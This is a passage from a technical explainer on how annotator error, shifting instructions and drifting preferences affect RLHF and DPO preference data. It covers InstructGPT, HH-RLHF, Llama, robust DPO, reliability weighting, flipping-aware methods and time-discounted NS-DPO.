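None of these releases appears to include planned repeats. On Arena, people write their own prompts, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that the same prompt almost never appears with more than one pair of models. Chen and colleagues did find 11,642 votes from people who had judged the same two models more than a month apart, but these were less than 1% of the 1.26 million votes they studied, and even in these the prompts had probably changed.

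Much less is public about the data behind leading models. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF book, that as of 2026 no open model has been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Lambert also expects developers to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones because of quality problems. A dataset without those batches would lack much of the evidence of what annotators learned on the job.

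### Instructions that changed during InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is one of the few projects that have publicly described how their instructions changed. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the instructions for their 40 or so contractors evolved as the team clarified confusing passages and worked out what it wanted to measure.

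The questions changed as well. Contractors at first judged whether a response was "potentially harmful", but this required too much guessing about how people would use the response. The team replaced that question with more specific ones, such as whether the response contained violent content. Some prompts therefore lack answers to some questions.

The clearest change came between training and testing, when contractors went from putting helpfulness first to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first. A careful contractor might therefore prefer the response that complies with a dangerous request when labelling training data, but prefer the one that refuses in the final evaluations. Someone who pooled the two sets of labels without knowing the instructions had changed would see a contradiction or a change of mind. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how much the smaller revisions affected the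 labels.

Their method also produced many labels from a single judgement. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. If a contractor mistakenly puts the best of nine responses last, eight of those comparisons are wrong. Usually only one contractor labelled each comparison, so there was no second label to reveal the error. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted because those from the same ranking were so closely related. The researchers therefore kept each ranking as a unit. In a dataset that lists the 36 comparisons as separate rows, one ranking mistake looks like many independent errors.

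Because they knew who gave each label, Ouyang and colleagues could divide the contractors into five groups and train reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. So replacing some contractors with others from the same pool would probably have changed the labels only slightly.

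### Batches from better and better models

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how HH-RLHF grew in three stages. In the first, the responses came from a language model that had not yet been through RLHF. In the second, the model usually wrote 16 candidates and an early reward model selected the best. In the third, the responses came from RLHF-trained models, which Anthropic updated about once a week for five weeks.

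The final reward model predicted workers' choices 74% of the time on the first tranche, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. Bai and colleagues conclude that better responses are harder to tell apart. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that always ranked the pair correctly would show this decline if the typical reward difference shrank from about 1.05 to 0.71.

But the third tranche also had only 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, half as many as the first, so the reward model had fewer to learn from. The group of workers changed too. Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved, which should have made choices easier to predict, but they add that experienced workers may have started having more unusual conversations.

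Workers' expectations may have shifted as well. In one test, the gaps between older models were smaller than in earlier work. The researchers attribute this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but they also suggest that the workers had got used to better models.

Meta's preference data for *Llama 2* (2023) shows the same problem on a larger scale. Over 14 weekly batches, annotators made more than a million comparisons and rated each preference from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Near-ties became more common as the models improved. For helpfulness, the reward model predicted 80.7% of choices when annotators rated one response significantly better, but only 54.7% when they rated the pair a near-tie. If 20% of all pairs moved from "significantly better" to near-ties, overall accuracy would fall by about 5 points (0.2 × 26), even if annotators were just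 as reliable.

Better models are the obvious explanation for the near-ties, but Meta also added annotators over time, and a new or tired annotator may choose "unsure" because it is the easy answer. The strength rating alone can't show whether the responses were close or the annotator had stopped looking for differences.

For Llama 3, Meta collected preferences in six rounds and made the prompts harder as the model improved (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It trained each reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. If annotators' preferences had drifted, the reward model would have learned a mixture of old and new preferences, while DPO would have followed the recent ones more closely.

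Choosing which models to compare can increase disagreement, just as improving the models can. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that the site collected more votes on pairs of similarly strong models because their ranking was the most uncertain. Such pairs should produce more disagreement even on the first day.

### Harder pairs or less reliable people?

As a made-up example, suppose two annotators label every pair independently and agree on 75% of pairs in January and 65% in June. For simplicity, assume that all pairs in a given month have the same reward difference.

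If each annotator picks the better response with probability p, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 75% means that p is about 0.85, and agreement of 65% means that it is about 0.77. At least three explanations fit:

- The responses became closer, and the reward difference fell from 1.76 to 1.23.
- The responses are as different as before, but annotators perceive 30% less of the difference.
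- Annotators now click at random on 23% of pairs.

A better way to test which explanation is right is to save 1,000 pairs from January, word for word, and mix them unmarked into the June work. Collecting more labels on the June pairs wouldn't distinguish between the explanations.

| Cause of the fall | Agreement on new pairs in June | Agreement on January's pairs in June |
|---|---|---|
| Closer responses | 65% | 75% |
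| Less reliable annotators | 65% | 65% |
| Some of each | 65% | In between, such as 70% |

With 1,000 repeated pairs, chance typically moves the difference between the two months by about 2 points, so a fall from 75% to 70% would be fairly clear. With 200 pairs, chance typically moves it by about 4.5 points, so the same fall could easily be luck.

Very easy pairs help distinguish duller perception from random clicking. When the rewards differ by 5, annotators who perceive 30% less of the difference still choose the better response 97% of the time, while those who click at random on 23% of pairs choose it only 88% of the time.

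The developer also needs to check which responses won. If everyone firmly changes their mind and labels the January pairs again in June, annotators can still agree with one another 75% of the time, but their new labels will match the January ones only 25% of the time. New instructions could produce the same reversal, so the developer needs to know which version of the instructions each annotator saw.

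Repeated pairs have limits. If the workforce has changed, agreement may fall because new people are answering, so the developer should look separately at those who worked in both months. People may also remember a pair and repeat their old answer. Zamaraeva and colleagues hid their repeats among other items, but people could still recognize a memorable response.

Old pairs can go out of date, as the question about South Africa's president did. They may also be too easy. A tired annotator might still spot the mistakes of January's weaker model but miss a subtle error in a long answer from June's model. The January pairs would then show no decline, and the developer would wrongly attribute all of the decline on newer pairs to the new responses. Adding some pairs from each new batch to the repeated set would reduce this problem, because later tests would include the harder material.

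Chatbot Arena accidentally acquired a rough version of such a set because it kept serving fixed versions of some models. Chen and colleagues point out that saved prompts and answers would be a stricter reference, since even an unchanged model receives new prompts. They also suggest asking people both which response in each comparison is better and whether each response is acceptable. This would separate a rise in standards from a change in which response people prefer.

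### What one label leaves out

Developers often discard some of this evidence before training. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* turns each HelpSteer3 comparison into a chosen and a rejected response, using only the sign of the overall preference. It drops the strength of that preference, as well as the individual preferences and reasons. If the overall preference is zero, the code uses the first response as both chosen and rejected. The two cancel in DPO, so the model learns nothing from the tie.

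Recording each annotator's vote can reveal a decline in accuracy that isn't visible from a single label. Suppose three annotators each independently choose the better response 85% of the time at first and 70% of the time later. The share of unanimous verdicts falls from 62% to 37%. A dataset that keeps only the majority's choice still has one winner per pair and no sign of the growing disagreement.

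Taking a majority also makes preferences look stronger. If each annotator chooses A 70% of the time, a majority of three chooses it 78% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the estimated reward difference rises from 0.85 to 1.29. A project that switched from one annotator per pair to the majority of three would therefore appear to show a growing preference for A, even though the annotators' preferences had stayed the same.

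Dropping near-ties can hide a change in the other direction. Bai and colleagues excluded comparisons with the weakest level of preference, and Meta discarded near-ties for Llama 3. As responses get closer in quality, this kind of filter removes more comparisons, and the remaining labels make annotators look more decisive than they were. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only strong preferences for its tests because people had been less consistent about slight ones. This makes the test cleaner but gives little information about how a model handles close calls.

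The strength of a preference does contain useful information. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 93% of strong preferences went with a gap of 3 or 4 points between separate helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale, while slight preferences most often went with a gap of 1. For Llama 2, Meta used this information by changing the penalty for each label to

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula and m is a margin that grows with the strength of the preference. With a margin of 1, the reward model must score the chosen response a full point higher just to get the penalty it would normally get for a tie. The change improved accuracy most on pairs that were easy to tell apart. But it also relies on annotators using the scale in the same way throughout, so if "significantly better" comes to mean something else, the margin will be wrong too.

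## How do stochastic noise models handle a bad label?

A developer who knows how often labels flip can correct the reward model on average without identifying which labels are wrong. The simplest stochastic noise models use one flip rate for every label, and more complex ones let the rate vary between annotators or between pairs.

### A floor under the error rate

Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators rarely make errors on easy pairs. If the rewards differ by 5, they should choose the worse response only 0.7% of the time. But real people sometimes click the wrong button even when the answer is obvious.

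Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, allowed for this when they trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors chose between video clips one or two seconds long, typically in three to five seconds. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that a contractor picks at random, which adds a 5% error rate that never goes away:

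P(the record favours A) = 0.05 + 0.9p

Here p is the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing A. The floor limits the damage from a slip, because no label can add more than 3 to the total penalty. A label that contradicts a reward difference of 5 adds 2.9 instead of about 5, and it pulls on the rewards about one-ninth as strongly as before. Labels on close pairs pull almost as strongly as before.

Christiano and colleagues assumed the 10% figure and didn't test it when they removed parts of their method one at a time. On most Atari games, human feedback worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of simulated, error-free choices. They suggest three possible reasons for the shortfall: labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors, and contractors working at an uneven pace. A constant error rate accounts only for the labelling errors.

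### One flip rate for every label

Suppose every label has the same probability e of flipping, on top of the randomness that Bradley–Terry already predicts. The record can favour A in two ways. Either the annotator chose A and the label survived, or the annotator chose B and the label flipped. Adding the two gives

p' = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If annotators prefer A 70% of the time and 20% of labels flip, A still wins 62% of recorded comparisons (0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7). When a fraction e of labels flips uniformly, every pair's distance from an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so the flips can't reverse the preferred answer in any pair as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

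Flipped labels shrink the estimated rewards, as random clicks do. With a flip rate of 20%, no response can win more than about 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.39. True differences of 3 and 5 are estimated as 1.22 and 1.36, so the reward model can barely distinguish a clearly better response from an overwhelmingly better one. Training on those rewards will shift the language model too little towards the best responses.

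Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, showed that uniform flips leave a model's rankings nearly intact when the examples are easy to tell apart, the labels are plentiful and the flip rate is far enough below 50%. The flip rate can be closer to 50% when there are more labels. With 100,000 labels, the required gap is about an eighth of what it is with 1,000. Their theorem covers a simplified task in which every prompt has the same two possible answers. It also considers only which answer ranks higher, so it doesn't cover compressed rewards.

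### Correcting the penalty

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, undo the distortion by changing the penalty for each label. Let L(A) be the ordinary DPO penalty when the record favours A, and L(B) the penalty when it favours B. They look for corrected penalties that average out, over all possible flips, to the penalty the unflipped label would have had. If that label is A, this means

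(1 − e) × corrected(A) + e × corrected(B) = L(A)

The same equation holds with A and B exchanged. Solving the two together gives

corrected(A) = [(1 − e) L(A) − e L(B)] / (1 − 2e)

We can check this by putting both corrected penalties back into the first equation. The L(B) terms cancel, and the L(A) terms add up to L(A) × [(1 − e)² − e²] / (1 − 2e), which equals L(A).

For example, with a flip rate of 20% and a model that scores A higher than B by 1, the ordinary penalty is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for one favouring B. The corrected penalties are −0.02 and 1.65. If the unflipped label favours A, the average corrected penalty is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, or 0.31, the same as the ordinary penalty without flips. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

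The correction doesn't identify which labels are wrong. As Chowdhury and colleagues point out, a flipped label pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than it would under ordinary DPO. Correct labels also push harder, and they outweigh the flipped ones because there are more of them.

An older remedy, label smoothing, uses (1 − e) L(A) + e L(B), which adds the two penalties instead of subtracting one. This makes the model more cautious but doesn't recover the original preference. In the example where A should win 70% of the time but wins 62% of the recorded comparisons, ordinary DPO learns 62%, label smoothing learns 57%, and the corrected penalty learns 70%.

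The price is precision. For the same guarantee, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as ordinary DPO needs when there are no flips:

| Flip rate | Recorded win rate when the true rate is 70% | Labels needed, compared with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 66% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 62% | 2.8 times |
| 40% | 54% | 25 times |

### Choosing the flip rate

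In the first test, a small language model learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels. Robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO reached 0.88 on the flipped labels, and label smoothing reached 0.83.

The researchers set the flip rate themselves in that test. They didn't know the rate for HH-RLHF, so they tried values from 10% to 40% and kept 10%, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. Robust DPO then raised the win rate of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO. The 10% isn't a reliable estimate of how often Anthropic's workers made mistakes, because the held-out labels came from the same workers and also contain errors.

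Labels on a single pair aren't enough to determine the flip rate. A 62% win rate could mean a true preference of 70% with 20% of labels flipped, or a true preference of 62% with no flips. Asking the same people again doesn't help, because both explanations predict that they would contradict themselves equally often. Researchers can estimate the flip rate only from pairs so easy that careful people would always agree, because every dissenting label on those pairs must be an error.

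If the developer guesses the flip rate wrong, the corrected preference will be wrong too. If the true flip rate is 20% and the true preference is 70%, a developer who assumes a 10% flip rate gets a corrected preference of 65%, and one who assumes 30% gets 80%. On very easy pairs, assuming 30% gives a preference above 100%. The corrected penalty then has no minimum, so training can keep lowering it by exaggerating the rewards.

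Knowing the true flip rate may not be enough to correct for flipped labels. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI, after flipping some of the labels at random. They compared each resulting model with one trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50% means no loss. With 30% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO fell to 34.5%, and robust DPO, given the true rate, reached only 40.0%. Too little data may explain much of the shortfall, since a 30% flip rate calls for about six times as much data and the dataset stayed the same size.

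### Learning who makes the errors

A single flip rate treats a worker who errs on 5% of pairs like one who errs on 35%. When several people label the same pair, developers can do better by estimating each worker's error rate with a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a system called reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO).

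They assume that each comparison has one true answer: A is better, B is better, or the two are tied. Each annotator has a table of probabilities, known as a confusion matrix, for giving each label when each answer is true. Someone who avoids committing themselves, for example, has a high probability of answering "tie" whatever the truth. The estimate then proceeds in rounds:

1. Start with rough guesses for the annotators' tables and for how common each true answer is.
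2. For each comparison, multiply how common an answer is by the probability that each annotator would have voted as they did if it were true. Do this for all three answers and scale the results to add up to 1.
3. Recalculate each annotator's table, counting a comparison that is 80% likely to favour A as 0.8 of a comparison where A is better. Update how common each answer is in the same way.
4. Repeat with the new tables until the estimates settle.

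Suppose there are no ties, Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Cal are each right 60% of the time. Ana votes for A and the other two vote for B. If A and B are equally likely to be better beforehand, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is. A is therefore 80% likely to be better, although it lost the vote. In the next round, Ana gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer for this vote, and Ben and Cal get 0.2 each.

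The method has no access to the true answers, so it estimates people's reliability from agreement. It gives more weight to people who often choose the likely answer, which makes their answers look even more likely. This works well for careless workers, but the method also rates someone with a consistent minority taste as unreliable, because that person disagrees with the others too. Huang and colleagues describe the true answer as a statistical summary of diverse opinions, not the one correct answer, but the calculation still counts every departure from it as an error.

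RGPO averages each annotator's probabilities of being right into a reliability score. It discards pairs that are probably ties and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. The weighting is mild. With a scaling constant of 1, a pair that splits five equally reliable annotators three to two gets a weight of 0.51, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous vote.

### What RGPO gained

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. The average reliability score was 0.65, where random answers would score 0.33. The share of pairs classed as ties rose from 12%, when every annotator's vote counted equally, to 29%. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and measured its win rate against older versions of GPT-4 on two benchmarks with AI judges:

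| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with equal votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without reliability estimates | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without agreement weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The reliability estimates contribute most of the gain, but on Arena-Hard, dropping the labels that annotators felt unsure about is enough to achieve half of it. The gains also varied by model. With DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, RGPO raised the AlpacaEval score by about one point but lowered the Arena-Hard score by about one. These experiments did not test whether annotators with low reliability scores were careless, and most of the lowest scores belonged to people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

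A second dataset, HelpSteer2, came without annotator IDs, so the researchers used each annotation's position in the list as a stand-in, giving six "annotators". Results mostly improved on this dataset too. The researchers argue that scoring differs consistently across the six positions, but one position may mix the work of many people, so a developer can't use its score to decide whom to retrain.

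The Dawid–Skene method needs several labels per pair. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, make do with one by using the language model being trained as the second opinion. If the annotator is right with probability η and the model gives the recorded choice a probability of q, the label is correct with probability

ηq / [ηq + (1 − η)(1 − q)]

If the model gives the recorded choice a 20% chance, the label is still 69% likely to be correct when the annotator is right 90% of the time, but only 27% likely when the annotator is right 60% of the time. An annotator's reliability is then estimated as the average of these probabilities over all their labels. On MultiPref, this method raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1%.

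Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on each annotator's true reliability, provided the model's probabilities already match people's real preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could treat the wrong labels as reliable. A model that favours long answers would rate annotators who also favour them as reliable and learn even more from their labels.

### Why independence matters

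All these estimates assume that annotators err separately. If three people each make mistakes on 20% of pairs, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

If they always err on the same pairs, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the second and third labels add nothing.

Real errors probably fall in between. Suppose confusing instructions mislead everyone on 10% of pairs, and each annotator independently errs on 11% of the rest. Each annotator is still wrong about 20% of the time, but a majority vote of three is wrong about 13% of the time.

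Shared errors also make the calculated probabilities too extreme. Dawid–Skene multiplies the annotators' probabilities together, so three votes for A from people who are each right 80% of the time make A 98.5% likely. If all three pasted the pair into the same chatbot, their votes amount to one opinion, and A is only 80% likely. Their agreement would also raise the model's estimates of their reliability.

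### When the pair determines the error

Some pairs may mislead most people. A fluent answer with a subtle error could beat a correct but awkward one, for example. Suppose careful annotators would prefer A 70% of the time, but labels on pairs of this kind flip 60% of the time. Then

p' = 0.6 + (1 − 1.2) × 0.7 = 0.46

B now wins, but the overall flip rate can still seem harmless. If such pairs make up a tenth of the dataset and labels on the others flip 10% of the time, the average flip rate is 15%. Correcting every label for that average lowers A's recorded 46% to 44%, which is further from the truth.

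Luo and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulation where label flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. Robust DPO, given a single flip rate, brought the overall size of the learned rewards closer to their true size. But the direction of the learned preference, meaning which features it favoured over others, was as far off as with ordinary DPO.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Flipping-Aware DPO, which estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. It predicts that probability from the lengths of the two responses, how improbable their wording is under the language model, and the difference between the scores the model gives them. The predicted probability replaces e in the formula for p', and training alternates between the flip predictor and the language model. A label with a predicted flip probability of 50% has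 no influence. Above 50%, it counts as evidence for the response the annotator rejected.

At the start of training, neither the flip predictor nor the language model can distinguish good labels from bad ones. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize odd cases, so Xu and colleagues first use the partly trained language model to train the flip predictor. Without this warm-up, accuracy in one test fell from 99% to 85%. Their proof that the predictor converges quickly also assumes that the language model's preferences are already correct.

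When the researchers flipped 40% of UltraFeedback's labels, Llama-3.1-8B trained with Flipping-Aware DPO chose the better response in 79% of clean test pairs, compared with 65% for ordinary DPO and 64% for robust DPO. Flipping-Aware DPO did as well with 40% of the labels flipped as with 20%.

This is partly because the researchers flipped labels by a fixed rule. A simulated flip model scored each pair on the same kinds of features, and they flipped every label whose score exceeded a threshold. A predictor that learned the rule could turn the errors back into useful labels. To make the test harder, they gave the predictor only the features based on length. But human mistakes may not follow a fixed rule. With no added flips, a smaller model's accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, while the win rate of the responses it wrote stayed at 67%.

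The method also can't represent an ordinary bias towards longer answers, because its features include how much the responses differ in length but not which one is longer. Suppose annotators prefer the longer response 70% of the time when they read both, but pick it without reading on a tenth of pairs. The longer response then wins 73% of the time. Flipping labels can only move a preference towards an even split or past it, so no flip probability turns 70% into 73%.

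Estimating how often labels flip for a kind of pair is easier than deciding whether a single label flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that on close pairs nobody can reliably tell from one label whether it flipped, even if they know the true rewards. Suppose a fifth of labels flip and A's reward is higher than B's by 1. A label for B is then a flip only 40% of the time, because honest annotators often prefer B too. If the difference is 3, a label for B is a flip 83% of the time.

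Their own method gives each label a separate weight and discounts those that strongly contradict the model. In their language-model test, it caught about 30% of the flipped labels and wrongly discounted 11–13% of the correct ones. It still beat ordinary DPO trained on clean labels, with win rates of 53–55%. It also won 53% of the time when they hadn't flipped any labels, so the weighting seems to do more than undo the added flips.

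### When error rates change over time

None of these models accounts for when a label was given. This may do little harm if pairs arrive in random order. Suppose the flip rate is 10% in the first half of a project and 30% in the second. A response that should win 70% of the time wins 66% at first and 58% later, or 62% overall, the same as with a constant flip rate of 20%. A uniform correction for 20% then recovers the true 70%. Giving late labels the same weight as early ones loses some information, but on close pairs the loss is only about a tenth of the information in the labels.

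The correction fails when the content changes along with the error rate. If the first half of the project is about cooking and the second half is about tax, correcting both for a flip rate of 20% turns the 66% into 77% and the 58% into 63%. The reward model would learn that people have stronger preferences about cooking, when the annotators were only more careful during the first half. Batches from newer models or on harder prompts could create the same false difference.

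Annotator-specific models average over each person's good and bad hours. Suppose one person is right 95% of the time in the morning and 65% in the afternoon, while a colleague is right 75% of the time all day. If the first person does equal amounts of work in the morning and afternoon, the model estimates their accuracy at 80%. When the two disagree in the afternoon, the model gives the first person, who is now tired, a 57% chance of being right, but the true chance is 38%.

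A developer could treat each person's morning and afternoon as two annotators, if the dataset records the times. That leaves fewer labels for each estimate, and small label counts were already the main cause of RGPO's lowest scores. The reliability estimates of Cao and colleagues change during training because they are moving averages, but they follow the order in which training uses the labels, which may not be the order in which people gave them.

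A real change of preference is even harder for these models to handle, because they can represent it only through the error rate. Suppose that in February 2018 five people were comparing answers about who was South Africa's president, and one learned before the others that the president had changed. That person's labels would then disagree with the other four's. Dawid–Skene would count the correct labels as mistakes and give the best-informed annotator less influence over every other pair.

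## How do models of drifting preferences work?

A drifting-preference model gives each response a reward that depends on the date. It can therefore treat "Jacob Zuma" as the right answer in 2017 and the wrong one in 2019 without counting anyone's label as a mistake.

### Rewards that depend on time

If r(A, t) is the reward of response A at time t, the dynamic Bradley–Terry model is

P(A over B at time t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, t) − r(B, t))))

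Statisticians developed the model for sport, where teams improve and decline. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) traces it to work by Fahrmeir and Tutz in 1994 and notes its role in Glicko, a system for rating players.

The formula alone lets rewards take any value at any moment, so Monday's labels carry no information about Tuesday's. Researchers therefore limit how much the rewards can change.

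One option is to limit the speed. *Dynamic Ranking with the BTL Model* (2021) assumes that win rates at nearby times are similar, because the comparisons from any single moment may be too sparse to rank everything. Son and colleagues instead limit the total amount of change:

|θ₂ − θ₁| + |θ₃ − θ₂| + … + |θ_T − θ_(T−1)| ≤ B

Here θ_t is the list of numbers that defines the ideal model at time t, and B is the variation budget. Suppose θ_t is a single number, the reward difference between two responses, and it goes from 1 to −1. The change uses 2 units of the budget whether it happens in one step or in 100 steps of 0.02. A speed limit of 0.05 per step would allow the slow change but rule out the sudden one. A total budget can therefore describe both sudden changes, such as new instructions, and gradual changes in taste.

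### Non-Stationary DPO

Son and colleagues use this model in a version of DPO called Non-Stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which works as follows:

1. Record the time t of each label along with the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.
2. Pick the time T whose preferences the model should serve, normally the present.
3. Use DPO's algebra to express the rewards at time T through the tuned model's probabilities.
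4. Calculate the usual DPO penalty for every label, as if the annotator had given it today.
5. Multiply each penalty by γ^(T − t − 1), where γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and train on the total.

Labels from the latest step get full weight, and the weight is multiplied by γ for each step further back. If γ is 0.99, the weight halves every 69 steps, so a label 100 steps old has a weight of about 0.37 and one 300 steps old about 0.05. As γ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

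How quickly old labels lose weight depends as much on the length of a step as on the discount γ. If γ is 0.99, a label loses half its weight in just over an hour when a step is a minute, but in 16 months when a step is a week.

As an example, suppose a project collects one label per step for 1,000 steps. Annotators choose A 73% of the time until 100 steps before the end, when their preference reverses and they start choosing it 27% of the time. The table shows what a developer would estimate from the weighted labels:

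| Discount per step | Estimated win rate for A (now 27%) | Typical error from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 68% | 1 point |
| 0.99 | 44% | 3 points |
| 0.95 | 27% | 7 points |
| 0.90 | 27% | 10 points |

Without a discount, the estimate is precise but ranks the wrong response higher. With a discount factor of 0.90, the estimate is right on average but less precise, because it depends on the equivalent of only 19 labels.

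### What the guarantee covers

Son and colleagues split the error in the same way, into a learning part that comes from having too few labels and a tracking part that comes from outdated ones. To balance them, they set

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

where d is the number of features that determine the rewards. When B is zero, γ is 1 and nothing gets discounted. In one of their simulations, with 8 features and 100 steps, the preferences move by a total of about 3.1, so the formula gives a γ of about 0.94.

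With this discount, the average reward lost by using the trained model instead of the best possible one for time T is at most of the order of

d × √B / n^(1/4)

where n is the number of labels. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many for standard methods when rewards are fixed. If preferences keep moving at a steady pace, B grows along with the dataset and the bound stops shrinking. This makes sense, because a larger dataset collected over a longer period mostly adds older labels.

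The proof assumes that the developer knows B, that rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, and that every time step has some labels. No public study appears to have estimated B for people who compare chatbot responses, so in practice a developer has to guess γ or tune it.

### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues created all the drift in their experiments. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on labels spread over 100 time steps, changed the source of the labels partway through, and measured how often the tuned model ranked new pairs as the final source would.

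| Simulated change | How it happened | Accuracy of NS-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| From US survey opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Gradually | Above 60%, against about 55% for methods that ignore time |
| From one reward model (PairRM) to another (ArmoRM) | Suddenly, at step 51, 66 or 81 | Up to 20 points higher than those methods |
| From a helpfulness score to a safety score | Suddenly or gradually | Over 10 points higher than DPO when gradual |

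NS-DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO was largest when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. With a switch at step 81, only 20% of the labels come from the new source, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the old one. NS-DPO's discount of 0.95 raises the new source's share of the total weight to about 65%. When the two reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, NS-DPO did about as well as DPO. Writing the time step into the prompt made little difference.

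NS-DPO also matched DPO on data without drift. Son and colleagues conclude that it is safe to use when nobody knows whether preferences have changed. But a discount of 0.95 reduces the 10,000 labels to the equivalent of about 3,900, which may still have been enough for the task. A developer with fewer labels could lose accuracy by discounting them.

The researchers calculated the discount γ from the step at which preferences switched from helpfulness to safety. For a switch at step 51, they used a γ of about 0.91, which gives every label from before the switch less than 1% of the weight of the newest label. A developer who knew when the switch happened could delete the old labels instead.

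Another simplification favours NS-DPO. In the two experiments with reward models, the researchers assigned prompts to time steps at random, so old and new labels covered the same subjects. If a real project moved from cooking to tax, discounting old labels would leave the model with little evidence about cooking, even if nobody's preferences about cooking had changed.

### Windows, restarts and dueling bandits

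Forgetting old data is an idea from research on bandits, algorithms that learn by trying options and observing the results. A dueling bandit picks two options at a time and learns only which one wins, much like a chatbot service that asks users which of two responses is better.

Researchers usually score bandit algorithms by regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best option from the start. *ANACONDA* (2022) explains why this measure fails when preferences change. Suppose option 1 is best in the first half of the rounds and option 2 in the second. An algorithm that always plays option 1 does about as well as any fixed choice, so it has almost no regret, although it is wrong half the time. Dynamic regret instead compares each choice with the best option at that moment.

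*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) proves two upper bounds on dynamic regret for K options over T rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is √(SKT) if preferences switch S times, and V^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3) if their total variation is V. With 10 options, 100,000 rounds and 4 switches, the first formula gives 2,000, or 0.02 per round. With 400 switches, it gives 0.2 per round, a much weaker guarantee. The analysis also covers preference sequences chosen by an adversary.

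Bandit algorithms commonly limit the influence of old data in one of three ways. Discounting gradually lowers the weight of old comparisons. A sliding window uses only the latest ones, say the last 100. A restart discards all earlier data at set intervals or after a suspected change. Son and colleagues tested a sliding-window version of DPO in their small simulation. It eventually matched NS-DPO when the window covered exactly the period since preferences had settled, but it took longer to train. Larger windows did worse because they included conflicting labels.

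Developers who want to know what annotators preferred at some point in the middle of a project can use labels from before and after that point. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) takes a weighted average of the comparisons around each date, then fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to it. This would help developers study drift in an existing dataset, but there are no later labels for estimating current preferences.

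### Forgetting only what has changed

Discounts, windows and restarts each forget old feedback at the same rate for every preference. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) argues that this is wasteful because people rarely change all their preferences at once. For example, someone who starts to want longer answers still wants accurate ones.

PEARL is a bandit algorithm that tracks how much evidence it has about each combination of features. In a standard bandit algorithm, this evidence only accumulates, so after preferences change, the algorithm stays confident in an outdated prediction and stops trying alternatives. PEARL compares each prediction with the user's reaction. If the error is larger than that user's recent average, it lowers its confidence only in the features of the response it just showed.

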